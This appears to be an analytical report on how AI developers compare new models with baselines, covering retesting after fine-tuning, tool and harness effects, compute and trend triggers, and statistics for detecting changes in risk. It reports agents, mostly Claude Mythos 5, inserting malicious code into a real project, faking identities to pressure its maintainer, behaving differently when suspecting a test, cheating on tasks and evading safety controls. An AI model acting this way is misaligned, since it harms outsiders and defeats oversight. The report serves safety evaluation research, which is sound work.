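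Any such rule would need testing on new models. If 300 tuned models cleared by the rule all passed a full retest, researchers could be 95% confident that at most about 1% of the models it clears are unsafe. Clearing all 2,700 derivatives in the Hugging Face census could still let through up to about 27 unsafe ones. That might be tolerable if the models could at worst insult people, but not if they could help someone make a pathogen.

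Until a rule like this exists, developers should retest safeguards after any tuning, because tuning on ordinary data has often weakened them. A few hundred harmful requests, including some that resemble the training data, would be an easy way to start. Developers can reasonably rely for longer on evidence that the original model lacks a dangerous skill, if its developer tested it with refusals removed and after a determined effort to tune it for that skill, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. They should not apply that evidence to a model that someone has since tuned on the dangerous subject with better data or methods than the original developer used.

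## Whether to compare the model or the system with its tools

An AI system can become riskier even if nobody changes the model's weights. With web access, a model can contact strangers as well as look things up. With code execution, it can run an attack program instead of only describing one. Memory lets it resume earlier work instead of starting again, and a longer running time lets it try more approaches.

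More copies mean more chances for something to go wrong. If one run has a 1% chance of a harmful action, 100 independent runs have about a 63% chance of at least one. Less supervision can have an even larger effect. If a reviewer stops 90% of harmful actions, removing the reviewer lets ten times as many through.

These are all changes in affordances. A developer judging whether a new model is riskier than an old one therefore has to decide whether to compare the models alone or the systems that people will use.

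The case for testing models on their own is that one result can serve many products. Tools change often, and a developer that offers six optional tools would have 64 combinations to test. If every company tests its models with the same simple software, a higher score is also more likely to reflect a better model than better software.

The argument for testing a model with its tools is that people are exposed to the whole system. A model may fail a hacking test only because it had no way to run code, and its score is then weak evidence about a product that can run code. Every test also needs some software to give the model the task and record its answers, so the disagreement is about how much software to include and whose to use.

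### What the EU Code compares

The EU's Code of Practice formally applies to models, not systems. But Samwald and colleagues write that an assessment should also cover the software around the model and the computing power available when it runs, as far as a developer can reasonably foresee them.

The Code's glossary treats versions with different tools or safeguards, and fine-tuned versions, as versions of one model. When a developer assesses a model's risk, "model" generally means all the versions that together create the risk, including the most advanced, the most widely used, and those with few or no safeguards. But when it compares models, the word means a single version.

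The choice of old version can change the result of the comparison. Suppose an old model scores 20% on a dangerous-capability test without a browser and 35% with one, and a new model scores 33% with a browser. The new model looks riskier than the old model without a browser, but slightly safer than the old model with one. The Code doesn't specify which old version to use. A developer that chose the version without a browser would also have to consider whether adding the browser could foreseeably increase the risk, because the test for a "similarly safe or safer" model covers affordances as well as scores.

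The Code is clearer about how to run the tests. They must match the model's expected use, for example by giving it equivalent tools and surrounding software. The developer must consider the products it is planning, and also those others have built on similar models, if it knows of them and can't rule out that its own model will be used in a similar way. The tests must also bring out at least as much of the model's ability as the relevant criminals could.

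A developer can't avoid this rule for long by releasing a model without tools and adding them later. According to Samwald and colleagues, changes that can require an updated report to the AI Office include access to additional tools and more computing power at run time. If such a change materially undermines the developer's case that the risks are acceptable, the developer has to finish a new assessment before releasing the change, though it can reuse any parts of the old one that still apply. The Code therefore mostly favors testing the system when assessing risk, although it leaves the developer to judge which changes are material.

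### What tools have done to test scores

In *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt to measure how much a model improves with additions such as tools, better prompting and software that lets it work in several steps. For each technique, they estimated how much more training compute a developer would have needed to get the same improvement from a larger model. Most were worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and some more than a twentyfold one. These estimates came from particular tasks and from models that are now old, so they can't be applied directly to current systems.

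How long an agent is allowed to run also matters. UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* summarises research that found that raising the limit on an agent's computing power changes its measured capability, the difficulty of the tasks it can solve, and how fast AI appears to be progressing.

In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored both 62.7% and 99.9% on the same day on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of puzzle games without instructions. The two scores came from different harnesses. A harness is the software that gives a model its task, carries out its actions and controls what it remembers. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that, in the Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. These features preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and summarise long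 conversations to shorten them (compaction).

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The two headline scores were also measured at different levels of reasoning effort. At maximum effort in both harnesses, the gap is 35.9 points rather than 37.2. Changing the reasoning effort moves the score by as much as 45 points in the Standard harness but by only about 3 in the Provider Adapter, where Astra is already close to a perfect score. A tester who used only the Provider Adapter would conclude that reasoning effort hardly matters.

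ARC Prize reports the Standard harness score to compare models from different companies under the same conditions, and the Provider Adapter score to show how well a model does with its own company's features. ARC Prize also tried Astra in a third harness, where it could run code, and Astra wrote its own maze solvers and planning programs. ARC Prize treats that performance as the combined work of the model and its tools. The people who set the human baseline had no such tools, so comparing them with Astra in that harness would not be like-for-like.

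These scores measure capability, not risk, and ARC Prize did not test whether better memory made Astra more likely to do something dangerous. But testing a model with a harness that discards its earlier reasoning could also miss much of its ability to carry out a long cyberattack.

### ChatGPT agent

OpenAI had to rate a system with tools in July 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web, operate websites and run code. According to the *ChatGPT agent System Card*, OpenAI treated the agent as High capability in biology and chemistry under its Preparedness Framework and applied the stronger safeguards. It did so as a precaution, because it had no definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

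OpenAI had rated its earlier model o3 below High, but the agent's higher rating doesn't show that the tools increased the risk, because OpenAI had also trained a new model for the agent. The higher rating was also partly a precaution reflecting OpenAI's uncertainty, which makes the comparison even less informative. OpenAI could choose safeguards for the agent without knowing whether any added risk came from the model or the tools, but it would have needed to know this to decide whether removing the browser would make the agent safe enough.

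### Live internet access in AISI's tests

In July 2026, UK AISI gave AI agents access to the live internet while testing whether they could break into simulated networks. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the internet, including some against real people.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
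|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Most of the 19 actions came from one sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent. The agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer into approving it. A human reviewer refused to approve the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

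AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they did not escape from anything. It had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, was surprised that AISI had not restricted the agents' network access and found the attacks on real targets "entirely unsurprising" under these conditions.

Access was necessary, since an agent can't message a stranger without a connection. But it wasn't sufficient, because AISI found no unsanctioned actions in the other 112 runs. AISI also names other contributing factors. The task was hard, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could succeed only by going beyond the intended scope. Nobody had told the agents not to use social engineering, and AISI had no monitoring designed to stop them as they worked. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) points out that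 such a test can give an agent an open-ended goal, tools, a way to search and realistic material all at once. It therefore uses incident reports to suggest research and doesn't treat them as settled evidence of cause.

AISI reports no runs without internet access, so it has no control group. Simply disconnecting some agents would not be an informative control, because they could not act on the internet however willing they were. A better experiment would randomly assign each run to one of three networks:

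- **Sealed.** The agent can reach only the simulated network it is supposed to attack.
- **Download-only.** The agent can fetch software but can't post, send messages or create accounts.
- **Apparently open.** The agent seems to have full internet access, but every outside site is a simulation.

The researchers would keep the model, task, instructions, running time and safeguards the same, and count attempts as well as successes. If agents on the sealed network tried just as often to get at outsiders, internet access would have given them the means to act without making them more willing to. If they tried only on the apparently open network, access would also have changed what they chose to do. The download-only network would be especially useful to AISI, which had provided internet access so that agents could download tools.

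Each run would also need to start without traces of earlier runs. In AISI's tests, one agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same task, and later agents found and reused its accounts, so the runs were not independent. The experiment would also need more runs. Nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs, or 21%, included an unsanctioned action. If the true rates were 21% with open access and 10% without it, researchers would need about 170 runs on each network for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

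Anthropic's misconfigured tests come closer to isolating the effect of internet access. Anthropic had told Claude that it was working in a simulation without internet access, but Claude was connected to the real internet. Without that connection, the same attacks could have reached only test machines. The mistake led to a real break-in without any change to the model or its instructions. This is good evidence that access can raise the risk of harm, but not that it makes a model more willing to attack.

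### Changing the model while the access stays the same

AISI later ran eight models through the same 100 simulated scenarios, in which a model could attack people unconnected with its task. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 never did. The model therefore matters a great deal even when the apparent access is the same. But every scenario included this access, so the study can't show how much difference it makes.

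It does suggest that more access would affect some models more than others. When GPT-5.5 held back, its reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles, whereas Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside the task. Both scored 0%, but GPT-5.5 seems more likely to attack if someone removes the obstacles. Mythos 5 also cited practical obstacles when it held back. In one run, it gave up because it couldn't send email or pass the human-user check to create a GitHub account. An agent that already had email and GitHub accounts might have continued.

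These explanations come from the models' own reasoning, which may not reveal why they stopped. The newer Claude models also suspected more often that they were in an alignment test, so their restraint may not carry over to real use.

Järviniemi and colleagues also found that a model's answers to questions can be a poor guide to what it does with tools. They returned Mythos 5 to the point just before its attack on the open-source project, this time in a simulation. They edited the summary of its earlier work to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. With enough of this evidence, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when it resumed the task, it attacked in every sample, even with 16 of these edits. When the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of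 25 samples. A test that only asked Mythos 5 questions would have made it look much safer than it was as an agent.

### A two-by-two comparison

An assessor can separate the effect of a new model from the effect of a tool by testing both the old and new models with and without the tool. The figures in this invented example are the share of novices who complete a dangerous task.

| | Without web access | With web access | Effect of access |
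|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 4% | 6% | +2 points |
| New model | 5% | 15% | +10 points |
| Effect of new model | +1 point | +9 points | Interaction: +8 points |

The interaction is the difference between the tool's effect on the new model and its effect on the old one:

interaction = (15 − 5) − (6 − 4) = 8 points

Moving from the old model without web access to the new model with it raises the success rate by 11 points. Of these, 1 comes from the new model alone, 2 come from web access alone, and 8 appear only when the two are combined. A developer that tested each change separately would expect a success rate of 7%, less than half the true figure. If it tolerated an increase of up to 2 points, each change would pass on its own, but the two together would exceed the limit by 9 points.

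The 8 points can't be attributed to either change alone. Going back to the old model would remove 9 points of risk and removing web access would remove 10, for a sum of 19, which is more than the whole increase. The opposite happened with the three AI developers, whose marginal risks added up to less than a tenth of the total. In both cases, the marginal effects correctly describe what would happen if one contributor were removed, but they can't be used to divide responsibility among the contributors.

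The comparison between o3 and ChatGPT agent covers only two of the four cells, the old model with fewer tools and the new model with more. A widely repeated comparison on ARC-AGI-3 has the same flaw. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% in that harness, so the gap under the same conditions was about 55 points rather than 92.

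The missing cell is Sol with OpenAI's features. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that retained reasoning and compaction tripled Sol's score in the company's own runs. If they also tripled it in ARC Prize's tests, Sol would score about 23%. The features would then add about 16 points for Sol and 37 for Astra, for an interaction of about 22 points. Proportionally, though, they would help the older model more, tripling Sol's score and multiplying Astra's by only 1.6. Astra's score also can't go above 100%, which limits how much the features can raise it.

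Before seeing the results, an assessor therefore has to decide how to measure the interaction. Percentage points are usually better for measuring harm, because an increase of 10 points means 100 more successes per 1,000 attempts, whatever the starting rate.

Measuring an interaction with this design takes about four times as many runs in total as measuring a simple difference between two systems with the same precision. All four cells also need equally thorough elicitation, or a difference in the testers' effort could look like an effect of the model or the tool. Each further tool doubles the number of cells, so developers can use the full design only for the few tools most likely to matter.

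### What would settle which unit to compare

Which comparison to use depends partly on the decision it will inform. A company that is replacing the model in a product that already has web access should compare the two models with web access, which gives an increase of 9 points in the example. If it is adding web access to the old model, the relevant increase is 2 points. If it is making both changes, the relevant increase is 11 points. Comparing the two models without tools gives an increase of 1 point, which is not the relevant figure for any of these decisions.

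Researchers could still test whether that simpler comparison is a good enough substitute. They would collect pairs of old and new models, set a margin for passing in advance, and test each pair with and without the tools that customers commonly use. They would count how often the new model passes without tools but fails with them. If this never happened in 50 varied pairs, they could be 95% confident that the true rate was below about 6%, and developers could reasonably use tests without tools to decide which systems need closer study. They would need separate results for capabilities and propensities, because Mythos 5's answers to questions gave so little warning of how it would act.

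The evidence so far favours comparing systems. Changing only the harness moved Astra's score by more than 35 points, and Mythos 5 attacked people but, when asked, answered that attacking them would be wrong. Until researchers have tested many more pairs, a developer should compare the old and new products with the tools customers will have, and test again before adding a tool that lets a model act on the outside world. A developer that publishes a model's weights can't control which tools people attach, so it should test the most capable combination it can build.

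## Whether an older model can be the baseline for a much more capable one

Comparing two models is easiest when they are similar. It gets harder when the new model is much larger and was trained on far more data with far more computing power. The new model may do things that the old one couldn't attempt, and tests that were once difficult may become too easy to show a difference. The EU Code's safe reference model doesn't help, because a much more capable model will score higher and so fail the Code's test.

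### Effective compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. It understates progress, because better algorithms get the same performance from fewer operations. *Effective compute* adjusts for this. In its May 2025 policy, since replaced, Anthropic defined a K-fold increase in effective compute as an improvement equal to training the baseline model with K times the compute. If a developer doubles its training compute and also makes its algorithms twice as efficient, effective compute rises fourfold.

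Anthropic estimated that between 2018 and 2024, compute for the leading models grew 4.2-fold a year and better algorithms contributed another factor of 2.8 a year. It informally guessed that improvements made after the main training contributed a further factor of about 3 a year. Multiplied together, these give growth of about 35-fold a year.

Anthropic planned to measure effective compute using the model's performance during training on data about subjects such as coding and science. Effective compute is therefore a measure of capability, expressed in units of compute. Anthropic called the method an open research question.

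### When a developer has to test again

Under the 2025 policy, Anthropic had to do a full assessment if a model had at least four times the effective compute of the last fully assessed model, or after six months of improvements in fine-tuning and other ways of getting more out of a model. Anthropic measured these improvements in calendar time because it had no better measure of their effect.

Comparing a new model with the last *fully assessed* model, rather than the latest one, keeps small increases from adding up unnoticed. If three successive releases each had 1.8 times the effective compute of the model before, the third would have 5.8 times that of the last assessed model, enough to trigger an assessment.

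At the growth rates Anthropic estimated for compute and algorithms, a fourfold increase would take almost seven months, so the two triggers would usually have come at about the same time. If progress became twice as fast, the compute trigger would come after about three and a half months, but the calendar trigger would still come after six. A compute trigger is therefore more useful if progress might speed up.

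The calendar interval was originally three months. Anthropic finished one round of tests three days late and found that frequent testing left its teams too little time to improve their methods. It extended the interval in October 2024 to avoid rushed work.

The current policy has no compute trigger. Anthropic publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. It also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model that is "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has publicly analysed. For a model used only inside the company, it must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that the model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. Anthropic does not put a number on "significantly", so it has more discretion than it had under the fourfold rule.

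The EU Code also lets developers choose the numbers. Samwald and colleagues call for lighter tests at trigger points throughout a model's life. Developers can define these points by time, training compute, stage of development, user access, computing power at run time or affordances. The list covers changes a training-compute trigger would miss, such as giving a model a web browser. But one developer could test after every doubling of compute and another after every tenfold increase.

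### Whether a compute ratio predicts a change in risk

A developer can calculate raw training compute before it trains a model, which makes compute a convenient early warning. But risk may not rise smoothly with compute, even if the model's abilities do. Suppose a novice uses the model to attempt a dangerous project with five steps, all of which must succeed. The novice has the same chance of success at each step, and every fourfold increase in effective compute adds 20 percentage points to that chance.

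| Effective compute | Success at each step | Success at the whole project |
|---|---|---|
| Starting level | 30% | 0.2% |
| 4 times | 50% | 3% |
| 16 times | 70% | 17% |
| 64 times | 90% | 59% |

The first fourfold increase in compute adds about 3 percentage points to the chance of completing the project, and the third adds 42. An assessor who knew only the compute ratio could not tell which of these gains to expect.

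Anthropic's experience suggests that such predictions are difficult. Its first policy called for a sixfold buffer in effective compute, so that a model would stay below a dangerous level after some further scaling. Anthropic later acknowledged that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish this buffer, and that its techniques could not predict one with confidence. It thought the risk was minimal at the time because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale. It then replaced the fixed buffer with informal forecasts.

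New tools or a little fine-tuning after the main training can also change a model's risk while adding almost nothing to its training compute. A compute ratio is a reasonable way to decide when to test a model, but it can't replace testing.

### The last level reached and the expected trend

A developer can take two baselines from its past models. The first is the highest level of capability any of them has reached, and the second is the level a new model would reach if progress continued at its previous rate. A new model can exceed the first baseline without exceeding the second.

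The Capabilities Index from Epoch AI, a research organisation, shows the difference between comparing a model with an older one and comparing it with the trend. The index combines many benchmarks into one score, and the highest score has risen by about 14 to 15 points a year since 2024. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025. At that rate, the leading model in September 2026 would have scored about 165 or 166, and GPT-6 Astra scored 167. Astra was therefore 17 points above GPT-5 but only 1 or 2 points above the trend.

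Anthropic calculates its own version of the index using some internal benchmarks, so its scores aren't directly comparable with Epoch's. Its models include other combinations of level and trend.

| Model | Compared with the highest earlier level | Compared with the trend |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Higher | 1 or 2 points above |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Higher | About 5.8 points above |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Lower than Mythos Preview | About 1 point above, within the margin of error |
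| Claude Mythos 5.1 | About the same as Mythos 5 | Above the older trend, but on the trend since Mythos Preview |

The level is the better baseline for deciding whether a model needs new safeguards, because people can misuse a capability whether or not anyone expected it. The trend is better for detecting a change in the pace of progress, which could leave developers and governments with less time to prepare than they had planned for. Risk can grow quickly even when a developer is on trend. If risk doubled with every 10 points on the index, it would grow 2.8-fold each year for a developer exactly on a trend of 15 points a year.

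A level baseline can also give false reassurance if it covers only capability. Anthropic concluded in May 2026 that Claude Opus 4.8 did not advance the capability frontier. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* criticises the company for treating this as a reason not to produce a new risk report. The post points out that the model had become less robust to adversarial attacks when operating a computer, though it doesn't claim that Opus 4.8 is unsafe. A model can stay within the old level of capability and still have weaker safeguards or worse propensities, so a developer needs to compare those too.

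### Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research

Anthropic uses a trend baseline for the risk that AI will speed up its own development, which could cause dangerous capabilities of every kind to arrive faster than safeguards. Under its current policy, Anthropic will consider the threshold crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically, probably because of automated research.

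Dramatic acceleration means that overall AI capabilities improve twice as fast as they otherwise would. Anthropic compares the new pace both with the pace it would expect without significant help from AI and with the fastest pace it has observed without such help over at least three generations of models. It must also be plausible that automation accounts for much of the increase, and it must seem likely that progress would accelerate even more if the trend continued.

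Because progress compounds, doubling its pace means squaring the yearly growth factor. In Anthropic's example, compute and algorithmic efficiency each normally grow threefold a year, so effective compute grows ninefold. At double the pace, a year would bring two years' progress, or 9 × 9 = 81-fold growth. A developer could also reach 81-fold without any contribution from automated research, by buying enough chips to increase its compute 27-fold while its algorithms still improved threefold.

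Doubling researchers' productivity doesn't count as doubling progress either. If AI helps researchers design twice as many experiments but they have no more computing power to run them on, progress may speed up only a little.

In September 2026, Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 had not crossed the threshold. The company saw no sustained doubling of the pace of progress that it could attribute to AI, and the model was not close to replacing Anthropic's researchers, especially the more senior ones. Tests by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, were consistent with this finding. But by August, Anthropic had become less confident in such findings, partly because it saw early signs of possible acceleration.

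A finding like this depends on where the old trend ends and the new one begins. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports Anthropic's estimate that, if the change came with Claude Opus 4.5, progress on its index sped up from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.86. The estimate relies heavily on Mythos Preview, so it can't show on its own that the acceleration was sustained or that AI caused it.

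### Whether a trend makes fast growth look normal

If assessors keep updating a trend baseline, fast growth comes to look normal. This is already a practical problem in measuring how well models work on their own. METR estimates a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. *METR Time Horizons now 10x/year* puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. Suppose a model has a time horizon of one hour and its successor a year later has one of ten hours. The successor is on the recent trend, but its time horizon is more than three times the roughly three hours that the older trend would predict.

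The starting date can affect an estimated trend as much as the data do. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimated that time horizons had doubled every 89 days if the trend began in 2024, but every 131 days if it began in 2023. Over a year, the first rate gives 17-fold growth and the second 7-fold. A developer that chose the starting date after seeing a new model's score could make almost any result look normal.

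Defenders of a trend baseline can reply that it is only meant to detect surprises. A developer that expects fast growth can prepare safeguards for next year's models and use a fixed limit to judge whether the resulting risk is acceptable. Anthropic's threshold is also partly protected against drift, because its comparison pace excludes progress that relied significantly on AI.

That is a good answer in principle, but the September finding shows how easily the baseline can shift. Anthropic placed Mythos 5.1 above the historical trend but on roughly the same trend as its models since Mythos Preview, and concluded that it did not suggest *further* acceleration. That doesn't settle how much of the earlier acceleration came from AI. Anthropic's answer relies on internal measures, many of which it removed from the public version of its August report, so outsiders can't check it.

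Another problem arises if other sources of progress slow down. Suppose capabilities still improve by 15 points a year, but would improve by only 7.5 without AI because computing power has become harder to buy. AI has then doubled the pace compared with a world without AI, but the pace is the same as in the past. Anthropic revised its policy in July 2026 to make clear that this would not cross the threshold. It reasons that the slowdown could continue to offset AI's contribution, so that progress would not accelerate.

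The revision makes sense for a threshold meant to detect runaway progress. But in the example, the company would already depend on AI for half its progress, and the hidden acceleration could become visible if the supply of chips improved. A developer should therefore report both comparisons, even if only one determines whether it has crossed the threshold.

### When the tests run out

A baseline level or trend is useful only if the test can measure the new model. To estimate a model's time horizon, METR fits a curve to the model's success on tasks of different lengths and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. If the model succeeds at most of the longest tasks, the data don't show what that length is.

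In January 2026, METR increased the number of tasks that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. It also re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models on the new set so older and newer results would be comparable. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the enlarged set as nearly saturated, meaning the best models were close to the top of the scale.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* treats measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with the current tasks. An early version of Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon was 11.3, 71 or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted cheating. The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, which is more than a year's growth on the recent trend. METR seems not to have published a time horizon for a newer model since June, and it warns that it may skip some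 releases.

If a test can't measure time horizons above 16 hours, an assessor can't tell fast progress from slow above that limit. If the trend predicts a time horizon of 24 hours and the result is "at least 16", the model could be behind the trend, on it or far ahead. If two models both score "at least 16", the newer one could be slightly better or ten times better.

Combining many benchmarks helps because new, harder ones can replace those that models have mastered, but the result can still be imprecise. Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 a score of 161.98 on its index, with a 95% interval from 158.20 to 169.00. At the older pace of 15.5 points a year, that interval covers more than eight months of progress. The top of the interval is about 7 points above the score. If the pace doubled, models would take about five and a half months to rise that far above the old trend. Until then, a score exactly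 on the old trend, with the same margin of error, could not rule out a doubling.

Anthropic has had to rely more on judgement as its tests have become too easy. Recent models have beaten the best human results on many of its automated tests of AI research, so Anthropic didn't run them on Mythos 5.1. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic's assessment in February 2026 rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff members. Staff who use a model every day may notice weaknesses that a benchmark misses, but their opinions are a poor measure of whether progress has doubled, and they are judging their own employer's models.

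### What would restore a usable comparison

The most direct remedy is to use harder tests on which the old model sometimes succeeds and the new one sometimes fails. If the old model fails every task and the new one passes every task, the test shows which is better but not by how much. When no single test suits both models, a developer can use a chain of overlapping tests, such as one that compares the oldest model with an intermediate one and another that compares the intermediate model with the newest. Errors build up along the chain, so the developer should rerun the oldest model wherever it can still do some of the tasks.

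Long tasks are expensive because someone has to measure how long people take to complete them. If skilled workers need 40 hours for each of 50 new tasks, and three people attempt each one, the human baseline alone takes 6,000 hours of work. That is about three years of full-time work for one person, which a large AI company can easily pay for but which would be a major expense for many outside evaluators.

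To make a trend comparison harder to manipulate, a developer could publish its forecast before testing a new model. The developer would state which older models it used to calculate the trend, what score it expects and how large a difference would count as acceleration. It would also keep one trend that ends on a fixed date, so that a new period of fast growth could not gradually become the baseline.

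A randomised trial could help separate AI's contribution to the acceleration from the effects of hiring more people or buying more chips. A company could randomly assign similar research tasks to staff using the newest model, last year's model or no AI, and measure how long they took to produce results of equal quality. The trial would measure researchers' productivity, so the company would still have to estimate how much any gains in productivity speed up progress.

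Data from ordinary use could show whether a more capable model behaves worse, even when no test is hard enough to measure its abilities. Suppose an old model works around a safety control in 1 of every 10,000 monitored completions and a new one does so in 2 of every 10,000. A developer would need to monitor about 240,000 completions from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A developer with millions of users can easily collect that many. It would have to monitor both models in the same way and give them similar work, since a new model that gets harder tasks may have more opportunities to misbehave.

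Incident rates are less useful for catastrophes, which developers hope never to observe. Near misses, such as an attack that a human reviewer stopped, are more common and could provide an earlier warning. But a more capable model may be better at hiding what it does, so a fall in reported incidents may not be real. A developer could check this by planting known violations in both models' records and comparing how many its monitors catch.

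## Whether a measured difference shows a change in risk

Two versions of a model can score differently on a test purely by luck. Suppose a developer sends 500 harmful requests to an old version and a different 500 to a new one. The old version gives 20 harmful answers (4%) and the new one gives 30 (6%), a rise of 2 percentage points. The standard error measures how much this difference would typically vary if the developer repeated the test with fresh requests:

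standard error = √(0.04 × 0.96 / 500 + 0.06 × 0.94 / 500) ≈ 1.4 points

The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the measured rise, from −0.7 to 4.7 points. The new version could be slightly safer than the old one, or it could give harmful answers more than twice as often, so the test doesn't show whether it is riskier.

When a developer reports "no significant difference", readers easily miss that the risk may still have changed. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) gives a difference of 0.0 points between Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Qwen3.6-27B, with a 95% interval from −16.2 to 16.2. The researchers don't claim a safety gap between the two models, but an interval that wide doesn't show that the models are equally safe.

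### Testing both versions on the same prompts

Some prompts draw harmful answers from almost any model, and a version that happens to be tested on more of them will look worse. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends giving both models the same questions and analysing the difference on each question. In this paired test, only the prompts on which the two versions behave differently provide evidence about the change. In both rows of the table, the old version gives 20 harmful answers to 500 prompts and the new one gives 30.

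| | Both harmful | Only old harmful | Only new harmful | 95% interval for the rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Versions fail on similar prompts | 15 | 5 | 15 | 0.3 to 3.7 points |
| Versions fail on different prompts | 2 | 18 | 28 | −0.7 to 4.7 points |

The first interval excludes zero, so the developer has fairly good evidence that the new version is worse, even though the two scores are the same as before. Pairing helps little in the second row because the versions have almost no failures in common.

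*V³AST-Bench* (2026), a safety test for coding agents, includes a much more lopsided comparison. The researchers saw safety failures from Claude Opus 4.6 but none from Opus 4.8 on 227 of 719 combinations of task and harness, and the reverse on only 7. Chance can't plausibly explain that split. But the researchers included only combinations where both models met a capability standard, so the comparison doesn't cover harm on tasks that only the newer model can do.

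A model may also answer the same prompt differently each time. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates this noise from the noise due to which questions the test happens to include. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two typical models that score about 50% have to differ by 11 points to reach statistical significance in an unpaired test. A paired test, which compares the two models on each problem, lowers this to 8 points, and also averaging several answers to each problem lowers it to between 2 and 4. Averaging lets a developer detect smaller differences with a small test, but it can't make up for a poor choice of problems.

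All these calculations assume that the prompts are independent, and safety testers often write hundreds of prompts by rewording or translating a few dozen originals. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the cost using school maths problems. Scores on 100 problems from 100 templates had a standard deviation of 2.7 points, but scores on 100 problems from only 10 templates had one of 9.2. The usual correction multiplies the variance by

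1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of prompts from each source and ρ is the correlation between their results. If the 500 requests in the first example were 10 rewordings each of 50 originals, with a correlation of 0.5, the variance would be 5.5 times as large. The interval would run from −4.3 to 8.3 points, about as wide as with 91 independent prompts. To allow for this, *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) calculates its intervals by resampling whole families of related prompts instead of single ones.

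### Showing that a version is no riskier

A developer that wants to show its new version is no riskier needs a non-inferiority test, which the new version passes only if the whole interval for the rise lies below the non-inferiority margin. With a margin of 1 point, the possible results are:

| Interval for the rise | What it shows |
|---|---|
| −0.6 to 0.6 points | No riskier, within the margin |
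| 0.2 to 0.8 points | Slightly riskier, but within the margin |
| 1.3 to 3.1 points | Riskier by more than the margin |
| −0.7 to 4.7 points | Nothing yet |

The second row is consistent because, with about 40,000 prompts per version, a developer can detect a rise of half a point and also rule out a rise of 1 point.

Small margins require very large tests. If both versions give harmful answers 5% of the time, and the developer uses a one-sided 5% test with an 80% chance of passing, the number of prompts it needs for each version is

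n = 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 × (1.645 + 0.842)² / 0.01² ≈ 5,900

Halving the margin to half a point quadruples the number of prompts required, to about 23,500, because the margin is squared in the calculation. The calculation also assumes that the new version is exactly as safe as the old one. If it is half a point worse, the developer needs more than four times as many prompts to have the same chance of passing with the 1-point margin. Pairing reduces these numbers. Wang's results suggest that it often halves the variance, which would bring 5,900 down to about 2,900, but those results come mostly from tests of ability, and the two versions' harmful answers may overlap less.

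Miller's planning formula for ordinary paired tests requires 969 questions for an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference. That example seems to use too high a variance for the correlation it assumes, and correcting the variance lowers the requirement to about 730. Many specialised safety tests have fewer questions than either figure.

A developer also has to set the margin before it sees the results. *PRISM* (2026), a study of ways to steer tool-using models, checks whether five differences fall within 7 points of zero, and all five do. The researchers acknowledge that they adopted this margin at a reviewer's suggestion after inspecting the main results, and that nobody had independently shown 7 points to be negligible. They call the check exploratory, which is fair, but a company that chose its margin this way to justify a release would have shown very little. With a 7-point margin,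 if the old version's harmful-answer rate were 5%, the new version could pass with a rate of almost 12%.

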